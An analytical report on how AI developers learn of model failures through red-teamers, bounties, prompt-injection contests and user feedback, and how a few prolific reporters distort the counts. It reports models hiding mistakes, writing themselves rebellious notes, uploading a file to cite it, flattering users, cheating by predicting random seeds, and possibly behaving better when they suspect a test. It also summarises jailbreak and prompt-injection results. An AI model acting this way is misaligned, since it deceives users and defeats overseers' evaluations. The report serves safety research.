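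Rules about reproducing a failure make reporting even harder. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. If a failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring on each try, the chance of seeing it at least five times in ten tries is about one in four trillion.

An average failure rate of one in 1,000 can also mean that one message in 1,000 causes the failure every time and the others never do. Anyone who finds such a message can repeat the failure and satisfy the rule. But running the usual tests more often won't reveal the failure if none of them contains such a message.

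During training, OpenAI staff found 27 summaries containing rebellious instructions, a failure they described as relatively infrequent. An outsider with a few hundred conversations would probably have missed it, even with access to the model.

Developers can look for rare failures in records of ordinary use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to search users' responses for signs that something went wrong. This could work well when a user objects or asks for a correction, but less well for the pharmacy chatbot's dosing error, because a parent who believes the wrong dose is correct won't object.

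### Slow harms

Testers usually work in sessions of minutes or hours, and OpenAI's biological bug bounty requires jailbreaks to work from a fresh chat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short tests may miss behaviour that develops over repeated interactions. It cites Anthropic research suggesting that models can become more harmful after repeated prompts that encourage self-reflection or emotionally sensitive exchanges.

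Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but it may also have had slower effects. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion post written hastily in an afternoon, argues that the model appears to have been a major driver of psychosis-like episodes and suicides even after the rollback. The post is weak evidence for such a serious claim, but reports from individual users couldn't settle it either. A researcher would need to know how the same people would have fared without the model, or at least compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

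The reporting routes also work badly for slow harms. A person whose beliefs have gradually changed may not think anything is wrong, and a worried relative may not have access to the conversations. If no single answer broke a rule, a bounty hunter has nothing to reproduce. Staff may not know which version to examine if the developer has updated the model several times in the meantime.

### Missing languages and groups

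Testers may overlook harm to a group they don't belong to. In South Korea, graduates of universities outside the Seoul area are stereotyped as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. People readily defend the stereotype as a judgment of merit, so a tester who has never suffered from it may not recognise it as prejudice.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities as red-teamers. The participants worked in Korean for up to 45 minutes, mostly with ChatGPT, trying to get a model to produce stereotypes about people like themselves, and rated the answers. Of 82 attempts, 52 counted as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful. Participants drew on their own experience; a private tutor, for example, had heard that parents in one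 area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities.

The 63% success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such text, because the participants were trying to provoke it. The study also had no comparison group, so other testers might have found the same failures. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, which suggests that outsiders would have reported fewer failures.

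The work was hard on participants. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, they became more conscious of stigma, and their view of their own group worsened. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some felt hurt, ashamed or anxious about their future, and one reported a pounding heart and began to accept the insults passively.

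All this happened even though the researchers had screened out seven applicants at risk of renewed trauma, watched participants for distress and provided a guided meditation afterwards. People who do similar work for a bounty would usually have none of this support. Yet 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time, and participants also felt empowered by helping to protect others from harmful AI, so the strain is a reason to support such testers rather than exclude them.

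If nobody from an affected group tests a model, the developer may first hear of a problem through public criticism. This happened with Luda Lee, a Korean chatbot whose operator temporarily suspended it after complaints about discriminatory remarks. A narrow pool of testers can also miss technical failures. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming data from 2022 lacks coding attacks.

### Dull failures

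In one of OpenAI's six cases, a model had worked out an answer with code but had been instructed to cite a source, so it uploaded a file to the public internet and cited that. OpenAI saw this more than once. The behavior would have interested few bug hunters, and a user would have received an answer with a link and probably had no reason to complain.

A user who did notice such a failure would gain little by reporting it. Bounties seldom cover these failures, and a false citation attracts less attention than a model that seems rebellious. Forlini's headline featured the model that told itself to feel no "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions, but found notes about hiding mistakes "many" times. Those notes are less dramatic but matter more to someone who relies on the model for accurate figures.

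Dull failures can therefore be common but draw few reports. A developer that ranks its work by number of complaints will tend to put these failures last.

### Models that suspect a test

In Apollo Research's alignment test, GPT-5.5 often seemed to suspect it was being tested. Apollo did not find it behaving worse when it showed no suspicion, but a model that behaved worse when it didn't suspect a test could make the results badly misleading.

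Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 95% of test runs. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.05% of runs, so they will need about 6,000 runs, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the model recognises every test, they will never see it.

Models may find outside red-teamers especially easy to recognise, because red-teamers often make extreme requests in artificial settings. Ordinary users don't stand out in this way, but they may not notice when a model misbehaves. Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning have a better chance of detecting that it suspects a test, but CSIS warns that future models may learn to hide their reasoning or leave things out of it.

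Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Some of the agents on the German wiki had apparently recognised that they were in some kind of test, but they still cheated by trying to work out the random seeds behind their questions so that they could predict the next ones.

### What each route can see

The marks below are rough judgments. "Yes" means a route is well placed to catch such failures if someone notices them, and "partly" means it can catch some of them under favourable conditions.

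| Route | Inside the company | Rare | Slow | Missing groups | Dull | Hidden during tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted red-teamers | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | They may get early versions, and the developer can recruit particular groups, but sessions are short |
| Independent evaluators | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | They can automate many runs, and some can read records and reasoning, but the company controls that access |
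| Bug bounties | No | No | No | No | No | No | Rewards favour clear, repeatable flaws in released products |
| Disclosure inboxes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Anyone can report real use or traces on a website, but staff may be unable to reproduce the failure |
| Public competitions | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Entrants make many attempts, but at the same set task |
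| In-product feedback | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | It covers ordinary use, but users rate one answer at a time and must notice the failure |
| Social media | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | People can share unusual cases and public traces, but dull ones attract little attention |
| Press | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Journalists can investigate hidden or gradual harm, but usually need a striking case |

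## How few people supply most of the findings

A bounty or competition can attract hundreds of people and still get most of its findings from a few dozen of them. Reporting concentration is the degree to which a few reporters supply most of the reports. Researchers have published figures on it for AI competitions, paid crowdwork and software bounties, and it was high in all three.

### Fifty people out of 464

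The best recent figures come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public prompt-injection contest. An attempt succeeded if text planted by the entrant made an AI agent take a particular harmful action. Most scenarios also required that the agent give the user no sign of it. The contest ran for three weeks on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with $40,000 in prizes. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

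The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and about 150 successes each. The other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes. Over three weeks, 4,800 attempts is almost 230 a day, so some entrants probably treated the contest as a job or used software to help them.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Their figures suggest that persistence also mattered a great deal. If the 50 people who made the most attempts also had the most successes, they succeeded about 3% of the time, the same as everyone else, and led because they tried 60 times as often. This inference is rough because the two groups may not match exactly. Experienced entrants may also have chosen harder models, in which case their success rate would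 understate their skill.

An earlier contest on the same platform was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. That is an average of about 31 successes per person, but few entrants may have been close to it. If successes were as concentrated as in the later contest, the top 11% of entrants averaged about 250 each and the rest about four.

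### Crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it paid people to attack its early models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 50 workers, or 15%, produced about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for the others.

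These numbers include attacks that failed. Workers rated their own attacks and considered about 35% successful. Reviewers who read a sample of 1,000 conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. A few prolific workers with unusually strict or lenient standards could therefore have noticeably changed the overall success rate.

Anthropic knew little about the workers it relied on. Only 115 of the 324 completed a demographic survey. Of those 115, none was aged 18 to 24, two were 65 or older, and one identified as Hispanic. Because the survey was anonymous, Anthropic could not check whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they tried or how well they did.

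### Bounties with very few successes

Participation in a bounty can drop sharply before anyone submits a report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early bounty for universal jailbreaks of the filters that guard Anthropic's models. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and could earn up to $15,000 per report.

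Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. Sharma and colleagues analysed 113 reports, so at least 70 of the active participants contributed none of them.

Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so at most nine people, or 5% of the active participants, got that far. No report did this for all ten. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made attacks easier to block than they would be in a real product.

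One report at first appeared to have answered everything. Staff investigated and found that Anthropic had installed the filters incorrectly, so some text still got through after being flagged. This may have been the most useful report in the programme, though it did not concern how accurately the filters flagged text.

Serious findings remained rare in later rounds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. For three versions of the filters, they report both the number of queries and the number of such findings:

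| Version of the filters | Queries | High-risk findings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 |
| Quick check, then a stricter one if needed | 569,000 | 5 |

That makes 20 findings in about 1.5 million queries. A fourth version, which Anthropic considered ready for general use, had an even lower rate, about one finding per 198,000 queries.

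The totals are so small that without one or two of the testers, the version that checked whole exchanges might have had no high-risk findings. Its two findings are also weak evidence that this version was safer than its predecessor. At the older version's rate, testers would have made about four findings on average in 226,000 queries, and they would have made two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time.

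No bounty participant found one jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have thought this version stronger than it was.

### The pattern in software bounties

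Software bounties have existed longer, so researchers can compare many programmes. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) identified 2,504 people who had earned rewards from 82 programmes by August 2015. About 60% had earned only one bounty. The top 20% had earned 64% of all bounties, a high share but well below the figures from AI testing.

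Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and looked at how many flaws each researcher found in each programme. Among the more productive researchers, the numbers followed a power law:

P(X > x) ∝ x^−1.63

Here X is the number of flaws a researcher found in one programme, and P(X > x) is the share of researchers who found more than x. Each time x doubles, that share falls to about a third of its previous value. For example, if 100 people found more than 10 flaws, about 32 found more than 20 and about 10 found more than 40.

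The pattern holds only up to a point, because there is a limit to how many flaws one person can find in one company's software. Maillart and colleagues put this limit at about 40 flaws in their text but about 400 in a figure caption. A limit of 40 would make it much harder for one person to dominate a programme than a limit of 400.

*A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) found much stronger concentration among reporters at Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform for reporting flaws in websites. Between 2015 and late 2017, 703 people reported 158,794 flaws there, nearly all of the same type. One person reported more than 23,000, or about 15%. The median reporter submitted ten, so the less active half supplied at most about 2% of the total.

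| Study | People | What it counted | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | Successful prompt injections | Top 11% had about 88% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | Attacks, successful or not | Top 15% made about 80% |
| Hata and colleagues | 2,504 | Bounties from 82 programmes | Top 20% earned 64% |
| Ruohonen and Allodi | 703 | Website flaws | One person reported about 15% |

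The shares are not strictly comparable, because an entrant in an AI contest can try thousands of small variations, while a software bounty normally pays only for the first report of each flaw. This difference could explain part of the higher concentration in AI testing.

None of these studies reports what share of an AI developer's ordinary reports, such as messages to its safety inbox or submissions to its regular bounty, comes from each person. Developers could calculate most of these shares, because they usually know which account or address sent each report. Until they publish these figures, the contests and software bounties are the best available guide. They may be a poor guide to thumbs-down ratings, which take so little effort that many more people can contribute.

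### Time, skill and persistence

Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution fitted their data slightly better than a power law. Log-normal distributions often arise when several factors multiply. Suppose one person has three times as much free time as a typical reporter, is twice as skilled and has a tool that works five times as fast. That person would report 30 times as many flaws, although no single advantage is extraordinary. Ruohonen and Allodi caution that the log-normal pattern is harder to interpret theoretically than a power law, so the better fit does not prove this explanation.

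Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's skill at getting harmful answers and found that some were particularly effective. In the early Anthropic bounty, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, and only by combining several reports.

Concentration also depends on how soon the other reporters stop. About 19% of the people on Open Bug Bounty reported only one flaw. Maillart and colleagues offer an economic explanation for why people leave a programme. The total reward for finding k flaws in one programme grew roughly as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45, so by the tenth flaw it is about a third of what it was for the first.

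Across all the programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly with each additional flaw, in proportion to k^0.19, where k is the number of flaws. A researcher who has run out of ideas for one company's software therefore does better to try the same skills on another's. New programmes drew people away from old ones. For each programme that opened in a given month, an existing programme received about one fewer report that month.

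Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each researcher has particular skills and habits of thought, and so finds some flaws and misses others. If they are right, a hundred reports from one person usually cover a narrower range of flaws than a hundred from different people.

A count of findings can also misrepresent who is contributing most. Hata and colleagues divided active bounty hunters into specialists, who worked mainly on the Chromium and Mozilla browsers, and generalists, who moved between many companies. In their survey of three specialists and four generalists, the generalists typically spent less than six hours on each flaw, while the specialists tended to spend several days. All three specialists said they liked the organisation and that making its product secure was one of their motives. Seven people are far too few to establish a rule, but the example shows how a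 generalist with ten quick findings could outrank a specialist who spent a week on one.

### One method, many findings

Someone who finds a working method can often reuse it with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups. Four each came entirely from one person, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

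The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person who had used essentially the same text in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A developer that counted these as 63 findings would greatly overestimate how many different weaknesses the contest had revealed. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so changing one word was enough to make an attack count as new.

Together, the five groups contained only 117 attacks, so near-copies that worked across several scenarios were a small part of the total. But the search could not detect attacks that reused an idea in very different words. It also ignored methods that someone used many times in only one or two scenarios.

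One person's discovery can change a model's results suddenly. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the number of successes rose sharply at about the time entrants discovered methods that worked widely. The models had not changed, so comparing their success rates before and after would have measured the entrants' progress.

Zou and colleagues also found reusable attacks. One needed only a new request inserted each time and worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. A person with such an attack can collect dozens of successes in an afternoon.

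### Pay, prizes and invitations

The organisers of a bounty or contest influence how much participants repeat themselves. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so workers earned more per hour if they finished faster. Some sensibly saved time by writing a sentence with blanks and filling in different words each time, but Ganguli and colleagues considered the results low-quality data.

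The 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes, including rewards for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. The organisers used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies and levels of skill. But rewarding the number of successes encourages people to repeat whatever works, and can encourage them to satisfy the judges without doing what the organisers wanted. In one scenario, entrants had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One entrant passed the automatic judge with an answer that repeated the word "week-end" 100 times.

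Anthropic later did the opposite with its jailbreak bounty, paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered only a few questions. These rules discourage repetition, but most of the money goes to the few people who can find a universal jailbreak. Someone who can get the model to answer only two or three questions has less reason to take part, even though a partial success may reveal a weakness experts overlooked.

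Money can't be the whole explanation, because Open Bug Bounty didn't pay its reporters and had the largest individual share of all. Ruohonen and Allodi suggest that without payment, people tend to favor quantity over quality. Bounty platforms also publish rankings and award badges, which give people a reason to keep reporting long after they have shown they can find flaws.

Invitations narrow the group before testing starts. Anthropic chose its 405 participants partly for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. This is reasonable for testing related to dangerous weapons, and the company did include some motivated newcomers. But people with past findings are more likely to be chosen, and can then add to their record. Platforms that rank incoming reports by the sender's past success strengthen this effect.

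Several developers may also depend on the same people. The 2026 contest covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI, among others. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on models with public weights. Much of what each developer received probably came from the same few dozen entrants, though it may look to the developers like separate evidence about separate products.

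### Automation

Ruohonen and Allodi argue that people could not have found nearly 160,000 flaws by inspecting websites manually, and that the most productive reporters must have used automated scanners. Looking for this type of flaw on one website requires only moderate knowledge, but building a tool to search the whole web for it is much harder. Automation may therefore widen the gap in findings between the few people who can build such a tool and everyone else.

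It also affects which flaws people find. Ruohonen and Allodi found that the most productive reporters leaned slightly towards less popular websites and supplied almost all the reports about the most obscure ones. They had expected these reporters to prefer well-known sites, where a discovery brings more prestige. A likely reason for the difference is that a scanner follows links from page to page and tests whatever it reaches, so its route determines much of what the platform learns about the web.

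One specialist in Hata and colleagues' survey described a typical discovery as taking "a few hours of my time, but days or weeks of computer time". Automated systems have since become leading reporters themselves. In 2025 XBOW, a company that builds AI software for finding security flaws, topped HackerOne's United States leaderboard. The leaderboard lists it as a single reporter, although XBOW is a whole company using a great deal of computing power.

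AI could also spread the work among more people, because a novice with a capable model can now find flaws that once required an expert. But if many novices use the same model, as curl's duplicate reports suggest, the number of reporters will grow faster than the number of different approaches.

### Results that hold up despite concentration

Some results hold up even when a few people supply most of the data. Ganguli and colleagues worried that a few prolific or unusually skilled workers had determined their findings, so they repeated the analysis with a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and accounted for the harmfulness of the intended attack and the worker's recruitment platform. The main results did not change. Models trained with human feedback still became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

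This is good evidence, partly because Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. An especially skilled worker was therefore unlikely to face only one kind of model and make it look weak.

Dziemian and colleagues make a similar case for their comparison of models, in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found no clear link between the success rate and the number of people who attacked a model, and concluded that the differences reflected the models themselves. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking, which should have kept them from favouring famous ones.

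The lack of a link is weaker evidence than it may seem. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers, so the number hardly varied and a real effect would have been hard to detect. A person who tried once also counts the same as one who tried a thousand times, so if three of the most determined entrants had concentrated on one model, its number of attackers would barely have changed.

A second test is more convincing because entrants' choice of target could make little difference to the comparison. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models, leaving out attacks that needed images when a model could not process them. The broad ranking remained the same, and Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearly been the weakest model in the contest, but in the second test attacks succeeded less often against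 it (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%).

The less active participants also matter. Hata and colleagues found that people outside the top 20% earned 36% of the bounties, and concluded that programmes need to keep attracting new contributors. Maillart and colleagues found that the total number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with an exponent of 1.10, so twice as many researchers would be expected to find about 2.14 times as many flaws.

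Ruohonen and Allodi are more doubtful, arguing that when a few reporters supply most of the findings, a larger crowd is unlikely to add many more. Neither study settles the matter. Maillart and colleagues compared different programmes, and a popular one may attract more researchers because its software has more flaws or its rewards are better. Ruohonen and Allodi inferred their view from the uneven distribution of findings and did not test what happened when more people joined. The effect of adding people probably depends on who they are. A hundred people who each report one flaw and leave would hardly change Open Bug Bounty's total, but one more person with a good scanner could add thousands.

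Statistical controls also can't supply attacks that nobody tried. Anthropic's 2022 data, for example, contained no coding attacks, even though the company had trained the models partly on computer code. The instructions hadn't mentioned such attacks because Ganguli and colleagues wanted to leave room for creativity. They thought that showing the task to more experts might have produced some. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found a class of successful attacks missing from the crowdworkers' data.

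## How concentration distorts the developer's estimate

When a few people supply most of the reports, a developer's records reflect those people's habits as well as its model's behaviour. The size of the error depends on how much they differ from everyone else and on what the developer uses the records for.

### What a report count measures

Reports come from individuals, so the expected number of reports about one type of failure is a sum over everyone who might send one:

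expected reports = sum over reporters of (effort spent on that type × chance of finding it per unit of effort × chance of reporting it)

The AI model affects the middle factor, the number of failures each tester finds per hour. If the model starts to fail twice as often, that number will about double. But a better search tool could have the same effect, and the other two factors depend on people's free time, interests and willingness to write to a company. A developer can use report counts to follow one type of failure over time only if all these other influences stay roughly constant. To compare two types, it also needs reporters as a group to search equally hard for both, find both equally easily and report both equally often.

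City governments have the same difficulty with complaints from residents. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) treats the rate of incidents and the rate of reporting as separate unknowns, and criticises the many studies that confuse the two.

### One librarian and forty others

Suppose a chatbot invents sources, such as books that don't exist, as often as it makes mistakes converting units. In one quarter, the developer receives 100 valid reports. A retired librarian who enjoys catching invented books sends 60 of them, and 40 other people send one each.

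The librarian spends 135 hours looking for invented sources (type A) and 15 hours on conversions (type B). She finds one failure every two hours, whichever type she is looking for, and reports 80% of what she finds. She therefore files 54 reports of type A and 6 of type B. The other forty people are just as skilled and willing to report, but they spend only 100 hours in total, half on each type.

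| Reports from | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The librarian | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Forty others | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Type A appears to make up 74% of failures, but the true figure is 50%. The error is the librarian's share of all reports multiplied by the difference between type A's share of her reports and its share of everyone else's, or 0.6 × (90% − 50%) = 24 percentage points. If she had sent a fifth of the reports, the error would have been 8 points.

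A developer that assigned its engineers in proportion to these counts would put almost three times as many on invented sources as on conversions. This would happen even though every report is accurate and nobody involved has done anything wrong.

The developer could instead give each person equal weight. The librarian would then count as one person whose reports are 90% type A, and the estimate would be (0.9 + 40 × 0.5) / 41, or 51%. This works because the example assumes the other forty people divide their reports evenly. If most of them had just read the same article about invented books, equal weighting would give the wrong answer too.

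### False trends

Suppose the librarian stops testing. In the next quarter the developer receives 20 reports of type A instead of 74, and 20 of type B instead of 26, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

All 54 missing reports depended on one person's decision. The forty other reporters sent 20 reports both times, which is the best clue that the model's behavior did not change. But if the developer had released a fix for invented sources in the meantime, it would probably conclude that the fix had worked. A standard statistical test would support this conclusion, because if each report were independent, a fall from 74 to 20 would happen by chance far less than once in a million times.

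A new, enthusiastic reporter can also make a problem seem to be growing when it is no more common than before. The developer may then delay a release or spend months working on it.

### False confidence

Economists measure how far a few companies dominate a market by squaring each company's share and adding the results. The same calculation works for each reporter's share of the reports. The librarian's share is 0.6 and each of the other 40 reporters has 0.01, so the sum is 0.6² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.364. One divided by this sum is the effective number of reporters, about 2.75. The reports from these 41 people are as concentrated as if fewer than three people had each sent the same number.

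Real programmes can also have far fewer effective reporters than participants. In the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 50 of the 464 entrants had about 88% of the successes. If successes had been spread evenly among those 50, and evenly among the other 414, the effective number of reporters would have been about 64. The actual number was probably lower, because any inequality within either group reduces it.

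The effective number measures concentration, but the developer also needs to know how much information the reports contain. That depends on how similar one person's reports are to each other. Survey researchers face this problem when they interview several members of the same household, and they correct for it with a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + r × (b − 1)

Here r is the correlation between reports from the same person. It is 0 if two reports from one person are no more alike than two from different people, and 1 if each person's reports are all of one type. The quantity b is the average number of reports sent by the person behind a randomly chosen report. That report has a 60% chance of being one of the librarian's 60 and a 40% chance of being someone's only report, so b is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 1 = 36.4.

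If r is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 35.4 = 11.62, so the 100 reports carry about as much information as 100 / 11.62 ≈ 8.6 independent ones.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.54 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 11.62 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 36.4 | 2.75 |

The last row matches the effective number of reporters because, if each person only ever reports one type, a second report from the same person adds nothing. The developer would have to estimate r from people who send several reports, since a single report can't show how consistent a person is. In this example, only the librarian sent more than one, so the developer would need records from other quarters.

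Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. With 100 independent reports, the 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from about 65% to 83% and rule out the true value of 50%. With 8.6, it would run from about 45% to 100%, although the usual formula is crude for such a small sample. The correlation also makes it harder to conclude that an unreported type of failure is rare. Its absence from 100 independent reports would suggest that it makes up less than 3% of failures, but 8.6 reports could rule out only shares above about 29%.

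The wider interval includes the right answer, but its centre is still 74%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for attack success rates, the share of attacks on a model that work. A confidence interval allows for chance variation between samples, but it can't correct for a sample that systematically favours one kind of attack, however large the sample. A thousand more reports from the librarian would make the developer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

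### Fixes that fit one person

The librarian's reports may also give the developer a narrow idea of what type A looks like, because all 54 are about books. Of the 20 reports from other people, five are about books and the rest are about court cases, medical papers and news articles.

Engineers could reasonably respond by making the chatbot check titles against a library catalogue. When they test this fix on the 74 old reports, it prevents 59 of the failures, or 80%. But it prevents only five of the 20 failures that other people reported. If ordinary users are more like those people than like the librarian, the fix will stop about a quarter of the invented sources they encounter.

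The librarian would probably be impressed. She could repeat all her old questions without the chatbot inventing any books, and her next few months of testing would seem to confirm the improvement. So the developer would learn little by asking only the person who reported a problem whether it had gone away.

### Inviting the same people back

Suppose the chatbot's developer offers early access to its next model to anyone with at least five valid reports. Only the librarian qualifies. If she works as before, 90% of the failures found before release will be invented sources.

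The company could worsen the distortion by telling testers what to look for. Suppose it now pays the librarian to search only for invented sources (type A), because they were the most common failure last time, and she again sends 60 reports. The forty volunteers together still send 20 of each type, so type A rises to 80 of 100 reports. Without the volunteers, it would be all of them. Type A is again the most common failure reported, and the company repeats the instruction.

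Police departments can fall into a similar loop when software uses past discoveries of crime to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove that officers can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the effect but can't remove it. Similarly, the forty volunteers' reports in the example limit type A to 80% but don't bring it back to 50%.

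Software that generates attacks can also narrow its own search. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured how much an automated attacker's attacks differed in meaning over 24 rounds of training. The average distance between two attacks with the same goal fell from 0.211 to about 0.11 in two versions of the experiment and to 0.151 in a third. For several rounds of one version, training rewarded attacks that used the most common four-word opening and slightly penalised the others. People get bored and change their methods, so the effect may be weaker among human testers.

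### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have much more experience with unrepresentative reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from health professionals, patients, lawyers and drug companies. News coverage, official warnings and lawsuits can prompt people to report events they would otherwise not have reported. Specialists call this stimulated reporting.

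Publicity usually influences many people at once, whereas the librarian acts alone, but in both cases the number of reports changes because people's effort or willingness to report has changed.

Measuring this effect requires a count of real cases that doesn't depend on reports. *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA* (McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan, 2008) obtained one for rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle that can affect people who take statins to lower their cholesterol. An earlier study had established how often statin users in a defined population went to hospital with it. The 2008 paper combined this rate with national figures on statin use to estimate the number of US cases, then compared this estimate with the number reported to the FDA.

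The FDA received reports of an estimated 31.2% of the cases involving cerivastatin, 14.2% of those involving simvastatin and 5.0% of those involving atorvastatin. Cerivastatin and atorvastatin could therefore have harmed the same number of people, and the FDA would still have received about six times as many reports about cerivastatin. The share for cerivastatin also rose from 14.8% before a warning letter to health professionals to 35.0% after it, so reports would have more than doubled even if the number of patients in hospital had stayed the same.

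These are averages for one condition. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* gives a much wider range for statins, from roughly 0.01% to 44% depending on the drug and the side effect. A single correction factor would not work for statins, and there is little reason to expect one to work for chatbots.

Lawsuits are a closer parallel to concentration, because a few law firms can file thousands of reports. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, examined reports linking the HIV medicine tenofovir disoproxil to the death of bone tissue. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases in the FDA's database, while health professionals had filed only 148. The reporting odds ratio compares how often a side effect appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others, with 1 meaning no difference. It was 157.9 for all reports but 6.33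 for those from health professionals.

The signal remained, at about a twenty-fifth of its original size. Canadian and Japanese data gave similarly modest ratios of 6.24 and 10.5, though the Canadian figure is based on three cases. Removing reports marked as coming from lawyers would not have been enough, because people recruited by law firms can also report as consumers. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it excluded one prolific reporter's account but kept reports from people who had copied that reporter's method.

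A large number of reports about one drug can also hide problems with another, because it raises the background against which analysts compare other drugs. In the librarian's example, type B's share of the apparent problem falls from half to about a quarter only because she reports so much of type A.

Reports about paracetamol, a common painkiller, show a trend driven by publicity. In *A Noisy Signal?*, Tezel Yalçın, Yalçın and colleagues (2026) counted reports to the FDA that linked the drug to autism. There were fewer than 30 a year before 2022, then 562 in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 1,051 in 2025, when US politicians urged pregnant women to avoid it. The number of children harmed by a drug taken during pregnancy is very unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in one year and then risen almost tenfold in the next. Consumers sent 98.6% of the reports. The reporting odds ratio was 69.8, but a review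 that relied on diagnoses confirmed by physicians found no clear increase in risk, with an odds ratio of 1.10.

Such distortions can go unnoticed for years. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) found a previously undisclosed rise in vaccine injury reports related to lawsuits, which made up most of the recent reports of some kinds of injury.

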